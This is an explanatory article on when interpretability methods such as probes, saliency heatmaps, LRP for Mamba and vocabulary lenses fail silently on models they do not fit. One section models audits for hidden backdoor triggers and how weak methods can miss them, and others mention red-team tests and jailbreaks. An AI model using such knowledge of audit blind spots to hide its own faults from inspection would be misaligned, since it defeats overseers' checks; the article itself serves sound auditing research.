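# When Methods for Analysing AI Models Do Not Work on a Given Model, and How to Tell

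## What it means for an analysis method not to fit a model

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Developers choose how a model learns, but they do not write the computation it ends up performing, and testing shows only what it does on the inputs they try. Researchers and auditors therefore also record the numbers a model computes, change some of them, or study its weights, which are the numbers set during training. An analysis method is any procedure for drawing conclusions about a model from these internal numbers or from the reasoning the model writes down.

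Most of these methods were developed around the transformer, and each relies on some assumption about how the model is built or trained. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists sensitivity to modelling assumptions among the field's limitations. A method does not fit a model when the method's assumption is false for that model. The software may then stop with an error, or it may run to the end and return a result that looks like any other.

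### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same.

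In a transformer, each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A standard layer adds to it twice, first from attention and then from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query for each token, compares it with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and copies more information from those whose keys match best. In "Maria closed the window because she was cold", attention can carry information about "Maria" to the position of "she". A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel. The MLP transforms each position separately.

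If hₗ is the stream after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the MLP add there, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

and, working back to the token's starting list h₀,

hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₗ + mₗ).

This sum is a large part of why transformers are suited to analysis, since a researcher can take one term and examine what it contributed. The sum is a simplification, because transformers also rescale the stream as they go. Barez and colleagues leave that step out because, for a fixed input, a simple rescaling approximates it well.

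After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Other language models depart from this plan. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks in a layer and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. One model in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses eight by default, plus a shared one that processes every token. State-space models, such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size memory that they update at each token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. A diffusion language model fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Latent reasoning models learn to do intermediate steps in their activations without writing them out as text. A looped model runs the same block of layers several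 times on each token. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a general form in which the model converts only the output of the last pass into probabilities over the vocabulary. Developers also combine these designs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model with both Mamba and transformer layers.

### The three parts of an analysis method

Every analysis method reads a quantity from the model, reports an output, and relies on an assumption to link the quantity to a conclusion. For example, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. A researcher might record the activations at a middle layer while the model processes true and false statements, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The quantity is the set of activations, and the output is an accuracy, perhaps 95%. The researcher can conclude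 that the model relies on a notion of truth only by assuming that the model uses whatever the classifier can find. The accuracy doesn't establish that assumption. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a property can be readable from activations and play no part in the behaviour.

The same description covers the other common tools.

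| Method | What it reads | What a typical conclusion assumes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | How much the output would shift if each input changed very slightly | A large shift marks an input that mattered | A score for each word or pixel |
| Logit lens | An intermediate activation, converted to vocabulary scores as if it were the final one | Intermediate layers use the same format as the last layer | Likely tokens at each layer |
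| Probe | Activations at one layer, with a label for each input | The model uses what a classifier can read | An accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations from a large body of text, which a second network learns to rewrite as sums of a few directions | Each direction stands for one concept in the model | A list of directions, often with labels |
| Activation patching | The output after an activation from another input replaces the original one | The rest of the model responds normally to the swap | The size of the effect |
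| Steering vector | The output after the researcher adds a direction to the activations | The direction carries one behaviour and little else | A change in behaviour |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point in statistical terms. They ask researchers to name the exact quantity a method targets and to list the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. They use the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found the one mechanism behind refusal, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards).

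Papers tend not to state the assumption. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers that made causal claims about model internals and found that none had a section on the assumptions those claims required. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, so the result does not give a rate for the field, but two human coders who checked thirty papers found a similar pattern. Readers who want to know whether a published method suits a different model will often have to work out the assumption themselves.

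### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure stops the analysis with an error. The most common kind of cause is a difference in naming. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, a software library for analysing transformers, gives the example that GPT-2 keeps its layers under the name `transformer.h`, while Llama keeps them under `model.layers`. A script written for GPT-2 therefore crashes on a Llama model when it looks up `transformer.h`. Fixing this takes an afternoon at most, and the crash produces no result that could be published.

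A silent failure is one where the method runs without error and returns a plausible result that does not describe the model. In the simplest kind, the code reads the wrong numbers. For example, version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library changed what the layers of Qwen and Llama models return. Earlier versions returned a tuple whose first item was the array of activations, while the new version returned the array itself. Code written for the old format typically took the first item of whatever the layer returned. In the new format, that item holds the activations for only the first text in the batch. These are real activations in a valid format, so later steps may well run on them without error. According to Dumas, the change caused "silent bugs" in many interpretability experiments.

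Software can catch this kind of error. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that arrays have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one and that interventions change the output. These checks caught the new format on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and does not guarantee correctness. They establish that the researcher is reading and changing the intended parts of the model, but not that the method's assumption holds.

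Checking array shapes does not reveal whether a method's assumptions are false. Suppose a researcher switches off one attention head to measure how much a behaviour depends on it. The calculation assumes that the rest of the model works as it did before. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly compensated for the missing heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. When this happens, the measured effect understates what the head normally does, and the researcher cannot detect the compensation from that measurement alone.

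Blank results are easy to misread as showing that nothing is there. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, a researcher who looks for a hidden behaviour as a single direction in the activations, and finds none, has ruled out one form of the behaviour, but it may take another.

For these reasons, a tool running on a model is weak evidence that it works there. A method's coverage is the range of model types, training methods and behaviours on which someone has shown it to work, and it can be far narrower than the range of models the software can load. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the small groups of components that produce a behaviour, reports this gap more openly than most. It can load models from a catalogue of more than two hundred architectures, but only six of its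 thirteen search algorithms have been tested on four model families. The other seven have been tested only on GPT-2, with a single language task.

### False findings, missed findings and other errors

A method can fail silently by reporting structure that the model does not have (a false finding) or by not reporting structure that it does have (a missed finding). In the best-known false finding, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that apparently responded to the emotions shown. Their analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, including plausible explanations of networks whose weights were random. Testing a method on random weights can only reveal false findings, because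 a method that never finds anything would pass. Testing for missed findings requires a positive control, a case where the researcher already knows the right answer.

Bad data can also lead to a wrong conclusion, even when the method suits the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model given sentences in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron (a single number in an activation) is active on all of them and makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron tracks "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias. If it tracks "male", the model is only expressing the gender stated in the sentence. No method can separate these readings with this data, but sentences about female doctors and male teachers would separate them. The paper also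 describes a real case, in which a refusal feature that researchers had identified on chat-formatted text did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

Badly posed questions also cause errors. "How much did this word matter?" has no answer until the researcher chooses whether to compare the word with a blank, another word, or an average over many words. Two heatmaps that use different comparisons can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many reported failures of such maps to researchers not stating a choice like this, or to their drawing causal conclusions from a method that does not support them.

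Knowing what fixes a fault helps to tell these cases apart. Better data fix the doctor example, and stating the comparison fixes the heatmap, but neither helps when the method does not fit the model. The closest statistical equivalent is what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the system poorly. More data then give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. The distinction is not always sharp, because an SAE depends on the text its makers ran through the model, and a poor choice of text can look just like a poor fit.

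### What a clean result is worth

Missed findings matter most when someone relies on a clean result. Suppose an auditor inspects models for a hidden fault, such as a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave. Before inspection, each model has a 10% chance of having the fault, and the method wrongly flags 5% of sound models. The detection rate, the share of faulty models that the method flags, then determines how much a clean result lowers the chance of a fault. The figures below are for 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty.

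| | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models that the method flags | 80 | 10 |
| Faulty models with a clean result | 20 | 90 |
| Sound models with a clean result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean result | 20 / 875, about 2.3% | 90 / 945, about 9.5% |

A clean result from the better method cuts the chance of a fault to less than a quarter of what it was, while one from the worse method barely changes it. Yet both auditors would report that the inspection found no fault. The worse method's alarms are also less reliable, since 10 of the 55 models it flags are faulty (18%), compared with 80 of 125 (64%) for the better method.

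*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general rule for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The weight of a result is the probability of seeing it if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence. In the inspection example, the ratio for a clean result is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, with the better method, and 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, with the worse. If the detection rate fell to 5%, equal to the false alarm rate, the ratio would be exactly 1. A high success rate does not help by itself. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, so a single failure is no evidence of which kind of model was tested.

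When a method misses a fault because its assumption is false for that model, repeating it adds little, because it will probably miss the fault again for the same reason. If the trials were independent, about 29 clean results from the weak method would carry as much weight as one from the strong method.

A method's detection rate also depends on the model it is used on. When an auditor quotes a rate of 80%, the figure usually comes from models whose faults the developers knew, often because they had planted them. On a model with a different architecture or kind of training, the rate could be 10%, and a result showing no faults would look the same. An auditor can check by planting faults in the model and seeing whether the method finds them. *CleanScore* (2026) did this for a related kind of audit, which tests whether models do better than they should on the public form of benchmark questions.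 With 100 source questions, the audit's main test detected none of the planted advantages of up to ten percentage points, and only 4% of those of twenty points. The team planned a larger audit.

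## Heatmaps that show which inputs mattered

A heatmap colours each part of an image or text according to how much it contributed to a model's output. An engineer might use one to check whether a model that reads chest X-rays responds to the lungs or to a hospital's label in the corner. Many heatmap methods date from when most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Some of these methods rely on features of that design that newer models lack.

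### Three ways to make a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is a gradient map. If S is the model's score for one class and xᵢ is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, the map gives that pixel the value

Eᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. For a model that computes S = 2x₁ + x₂, the map is (2, 1) for every image. Researchers often multiply the gradient by the input. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4 this gives 6 and 4, which add up to the score of 10. Both versions need only a model with computable gradients, so they run on almost any neural network. They mislead when the score has levelled off, because a pixel can then matter a great deal while a tiny change to it has no effect. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative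 gradients on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.

Grad-CAM starts from a layer near the end of the network instead of from the pixels. In a convolutional network, that layer's activations form a stack of grids, the channels, and each channel is a coarse map of where one filter responded. Write Aₖ(u, v) for channel k at row u and column v of a grid with H rows and W columns. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight by averaging its gradient over the grid:

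αₖ = (1 / HW) Σᵤ,ᵥ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(u, v)

It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Software enlarges L to the size of the image. The calculation makes sense only if each cell of the grid still corresponds to a place in the image and each channel stands for a pattern that a single weight can describe.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the score, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every step. In the example above, LRP divides the score of 10 into 6 and 4, as gradient times input does. The two methods also agree on deeper networks that have no bias terms and whose only non-linear step is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Other kinds of layer need their own propagation rules, which someone has to derive.

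### The randomisation test

Researchers often chose among these methods by how convincing the heatmaps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the heatmaps depended on what the model had learned. They took Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. After each stage, they made a new heatmap of the same image and measured how similar it was to the original heatmap. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

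Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply the outputs of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline remains visible even when the gradient changes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps for VGG, another convolutional network, also still show a bird after several blocks of weights are randomised.

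In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that they no longer matched the images, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The team found that such maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

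Later work accepted the principle but disputed what the test could establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct map of the trained model should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do so too, so similar maps need not mean that the method ignores the model. To avoid this problem, they built new tasks, including one where each input paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso on a network trained for this task and both pictures on a random network, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. The comparison rests on example maps judged by eye, but it shows that the 2018 result does not hold for every task. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that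 the test may be too weak to rank methods.

The choice of similarity measure matters as well. One common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and includes the factor

(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them to pass. The original experiments contain a sign of the same problem, since Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues passed, scored about as high on SSIM as the two methods that failed.

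Binder and colleagues also questioned the randomisation itself. A model can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ(x) does not depend on a patch of grass, the output cannot either, whatever g is, so a correct map should leave the grass blank both before and after g is randomised. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the original computation. In ResNet-34, a convolutional network with such connections, randomising some layers left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the old ones, so a correct map should have changed little. When the team instead covered parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that had beaten them on the randomisation test.

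The test is most informative when it randomises the whole network, on a task where a trained and an untrained model should respond to different things. An unchanged map is then strong evidence against the method, but a changed map is only weak evidence for it, because a method that produced random noise would also give a different map. Researchers still use the test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it layer by layer to an image transformer, and other work extends the idea to sparse autoencoders.

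### Grad-CAM on transformers and hybrid networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It produces a list of activations, one per token, instead of the stack of grids that Grad-CAM weights. The usual workaround, which *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) follows, is to take the activations at a normalisation step near the end of the model and arrange them in a grid that matches the positions of their patches. For example, a 64 × 64 pixel image cut into 4 × 4 pixel patches gives 256 tokens, which fill a 16 × 16 grid. Grad-CAM then treats each number in an activation as a channel.

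This rearrangement always runs, even when the result is meaningless. Attention mixes information across positions at every layer, so by the end the token for the top-left patch may hold evidence from anywhere in the image. The map also depends on where the tokens are extracted. Many vision transformers compute the class scores from one extra token, the class token. The patch tokens at the output of the last block can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are exactly zero and the map is blank. Taking the tokens from inside the last block, before its attention step, avoids this.

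*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible substitutes for the channels, including attention matrices, the outputs of single attention heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each gives a mathematically different heatmap. The paper identifies 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers, most of which did not describe the adaptation fully enough for a reader to know what had been computed.

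Grad-CAM can also fail for reasons unrelated to attention. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier, 2024) compared heatmaps with data from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of an image that best identify the object. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels and 0 means no relation. Most models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. CAFormer, a hybrid of convolution and attention, scored 0.17, and ConvFormer, which uses convolution without attention, scored −0.04. Both classify about 83% of ImageNet images correctly, so the models themselves were working.

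Chamas and colleagues suspect StarReLU, an activation function that both models use. An ordinary ReLU never outputs a negative number, but StarReLU adds a learned constant, so its output can be negative. Suppose two channels with equal weights have the values 0.8 and −1.0 at one position. Grad-CAM adds them, gets −0.2 and sets the position to zero, which erases the positive evidence. The team's fix, Threshold-Grad-CAM, removes negative values from each channel before adding the channels together, then drops weak values from the finished map.

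| Model | Correlation with human maps, Grad-CAM | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| CAFormer | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| FastViT-SA36 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The gains for ConvFormer and CAFormer are far larger than any other model's, which fits the explanation, although the team did not report replacing StarReLU to confirm it. They also chose the cut-off for weak values because it worked best on the ClickMe data. Agreement with people is an indirect measure. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, its heatmap should differ from human players' choices, and a repair that made them match would hide the fault.

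### Why LRP breaks on Mamba

State-space models such as Mamba cause a different problem, and in this case the mathematics shows exactly where it arises. At step t, with input xₜ, Mamba updates its memory h and computes an output yₜ:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here A controls how much of the memory is kept, B controls how much of the new input enters it, and C controls what the model reads out. In older state-space models these were fixed after training, but Mamba computes them from each input, which lets it keep some tokens and ignore others. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) applied the basic form of LRP, gradient times input, and found three places where it violates conservation.

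In this recurrence, for example, an input affects the result both as content, through Bₜxₜ, and by setting A, B and C. The gradient includes both effects, so the relevance assigned to the inputs no longer matches the relevance passed back from the output.

Another is the gate, where Mamba multiplies the output of the recurrence by a second quantity computed from the same input. If both factors equal x and x is 3, the product is 9. Its gradient is 2x, or 6, so gradient times input is 18, twice the product. Relevance that bypasses the block through a skip connection is not doubled, so the balance between inputs in the heatmap can change.

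The third is Mamba's activation function, SiLU, which computes y = xσ(x), where σ is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1. Gradient times input gives xσ(x) + x²σ′(x), which exceeds the output by x²σ′(x). At x = 1, the output is 0.73, but the method gives 0.93.

MambaLRP restores the balance by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass. It freezes σ(x) in the activation function and A, B and C in the recurrence. For a gate with factors a and b, it writes the product as

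y = ½ab + ½[ab]

and freezes the part in square brackets, which halves the gradient. The model's outputs don't change, and the heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass. There is a price, however. An input now gets no credit for its effect on A, B and C, so a word that matters mainly because it makes the model forget earlier text may receive too little relevance.

To compare methods, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed parts of the input in two orders, from most to least relevant and the reverse, and measured the gap between the resulting curves of the model's score. A random ranking gives a gap of about zero, and higher is better. On ImageNet with Vim-S, a Mamba model for images, gradient times input scored −0.02, an LRP version without Mamba-specific rules 2.55, and MambaLRP 4.72. Leaving out the gate or SiLU rule lowered MambaLRP's score to 4.02 and 4.62 respectively. Leaving out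 the rule for the recurrence lowered it to 0.14, far below the 2.55 for LRP without any Mamba-specific rules, so using only some of the rules can be worse than using none.

Gradient times input can do worse than a random ranking. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba language model that sorted short biographies by medical occupation, it scored −1.43, compared with 7.08 for MambaLRP. The negative score means that removing the words it ranked highest affected the model's output less than removing those it ranked lowest. A reader could not have detected this from the heatmap alone.

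Human attention is less useful for judging these maps. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with eye-tracking records. On natural images, the maps covered nearly the same area as people's gaze, but their intensities had almost no linear correlation with it. The maps may be wrong, or the model may use the image differently from people, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

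### Distance from the model's own mechanism

These failures suggest choosing a heatmap method that suits how the model reaches its answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) proposes, with a protocol for testing the hypothesis, that a heatmap's faithfulness is limited by the distance between how it is calculated and how the model makes its decision. A method is close if it reads the quantities that carry information to the answer. Reconstructing importance from gradients increases the distance, as does using a coarse grid.

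They trained four models to recognise nine classes of defect pattern on silicon wafer maps: two convolutional networks, a standard vision transformer (ViT-Tiny), and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its activations in a spatial grid. They used Grad-CAM on the three models with grids. For ViT-Tiny they used Attention Rollout, which averages the attention heads in each layer, accounts for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token. Their main measure, Deletion AUC, sets pixels to zero in the heatmap's order, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the model's confidence curve. A low value means the top-ranked pixels mattered.

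Averaged over three training runs, Attention Rollout scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on Swin-Tiny and 0.495 and 0.525 on the convolutional networks. The controls, from one run of each model, are as informative as the main result. They include RISE, which doesn't use the model's internals and instead records how the output changes under 4,000 random masks.

| Model and method | Heatmap order | Random order | RISE | Heatmap order, blurring instead of zeroing |
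|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.093 | not reported |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

On ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM did no better than deleting pixels at random. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between method and model. But Grad-CAM also scored about the same as random deletion on the two convolutional networks, the kind of model it was designed for. On ResNet18 it produced nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes. The coarseness of the maps may be part of the reason, since Swin-Tiny's final grid on these small images is only 2 × 2. A simpler explanation for ViT-Tiny is that the team may have read the patch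 tokens after the point where the tokens' gradients vanish. They applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and their printed example map is blank, as it would be in that case. A map taken from slightly earlier in the model might have scored better.

The evidence that closeness helps is stronger within the attention-based methods. Using only the last layer's attention on ViT-Tiny gave 0.367, between Grad-CAM and the full Rollout. Yet RISE, which doesn't use the model's internals, beat every other method on the wafers. RISE had an advantage in the deletion test, though, because its masks black out pixels in much the same way.

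The ranking also depended on how the test removed pixels. Blurring them instead of setting them to zero moved Attention Rollout from first place to third and put ResNet18 with Grad-CAM first. On a wafer map, zero means "no chip here", so zeroing is the more natural way to remove evidence, while blurring can leave traces of a defect. For ordinary photographs, neither choice is obviously right.

The results did not hold on a second data set, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of objects and materials with and without defects. Of the models' assigned methods, Attention Rollout had the worst Deletion AUC, at 0.770, and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best, at 0.413. RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models with grids. This part of the study used one training run and models already trained on ImageNet, so it cannot identify the cause. Jia and colleagues recommend checking each combination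 of model and method against a random ordering and RISE, using more than one way of removing pixels. MVTec AD also comes with outlines of the true defects, and Attention Rollout overlapped them more than any other method did, so a heatmap can mark the defect correctly and still be a poor guide to which pixels the model used.

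## Vocabulary lenses, patching and steering across ordinary transformers

Many of the heatmap failures arose when researchers applied a method to a new architecture. Lenses, activation patching and steering vectors can work on one model and fail on another even when both have the same broad design. The models below are all transformers that generate text from left to right, with a residual stream and attention in every layer, but they differ in size, training and smaller design choices.

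### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. It rescales the activation hₗ at layer l and multiplies it by W_U, the fixed matrix, with one row for each token, that the model uses to produce its vocabulary scores:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after finding that it gave sensible results on GPT-2. Very early layers often produced nonsense, later ones produced words of roughly the right kind, and the last ones converged on the model's actual prediction. For example, one early guess for what followed "model with 175" was "million".

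The lens assumes that all layers use the same coding. The post gives two reasons why this might be true of GPT-2. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model does not have to keep one coding. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and an activation's first number is the score for "cat" and its second the score for "dog". The activation (3, 1) then means "cat". A model could store the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3), and rotate it back in a later layer. Its output would be identical, but the lens would report "dog" for the layers in between.

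The lens's second assumption is that what later layers add can be ignored. The model's final activation is hₗ plus those additions, and the lens in effect replaces them with zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is a poor substitute if later layers add something large on every input.

They found that the lens worked badly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. Someone who trusted the lens could mistake this for a finding about how long these models retain their input.

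The lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the resulting word frequencies with those of the model's final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, on a scale where 0 means identical. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

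A comment on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* suggests one possible cause. The vectors GPT-Neo uses to represent input tokens share a large constant offset, since their average length is 11.4 and their average vector has length 11. This offset could distort the lens's output if it persisted until the last layer removed it. Including the model's last layer in the lens helps on GPT-Neo, though Belrose and colleagues found only a partial improvement. The comment does not test whether the offset is responsible.

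### Correcting for change across layers

The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train the matrix Aₗ and the list bₗ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Aₗ can undo a rotation, and bₗ approximates what later layers add on average. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better on every model family they tried. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

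Training the lens to match the final prediction causes a different problem, because the lens can learn to guess an answer that the model has not yet computed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. On one prompt the step was "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, in some layers. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from bₗ, which is the same for every input, so its better predictions there contain almost no extra information about the text.

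Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, which measures what an activation does to the output. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final activation would move if each number in hₗ moved slightly. The team computes it for a token at position t and for every position t′ from t onwards, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

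Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

In the two-word example, later layers turn the activation back, so Jₗ applies the same turn and the lens recovers (3, 1), or "cat". If Jₗ leaves the activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, notes.

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. On multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as erasing the direction from either other lens. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. A researcher who ranked lenses by agreement with the model's output would therefore choose the tuned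 lens, which is the least useful for finding intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens has blind spots of its own. Gurnee and colleagues report that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model, and that it can only name concepts that correspond to a single token. The averaging also matters. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. For a direction v of length 1, they break the lens's response into three factors:

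‖Jₗv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. On four open models, the lens's directions were more consistent than random ones, as the theory predicts. The lens will therefore tend to miss a concept whose effect depends heavily on context, even if the model relies on it.

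Evidence from other models is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, reports that the paper's core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and give false positives for others, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

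One of the post's two measures was recovery of the next token, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens weakest. The other was prediction of tokens up to five places ahead, and that result is harder to dismiss because the lens averages over later positions. However, the author computed the Jacobians from at most 150 text sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether small models have the structure their lens is meant to detect. None of these comparisons covers latent reasoning models.

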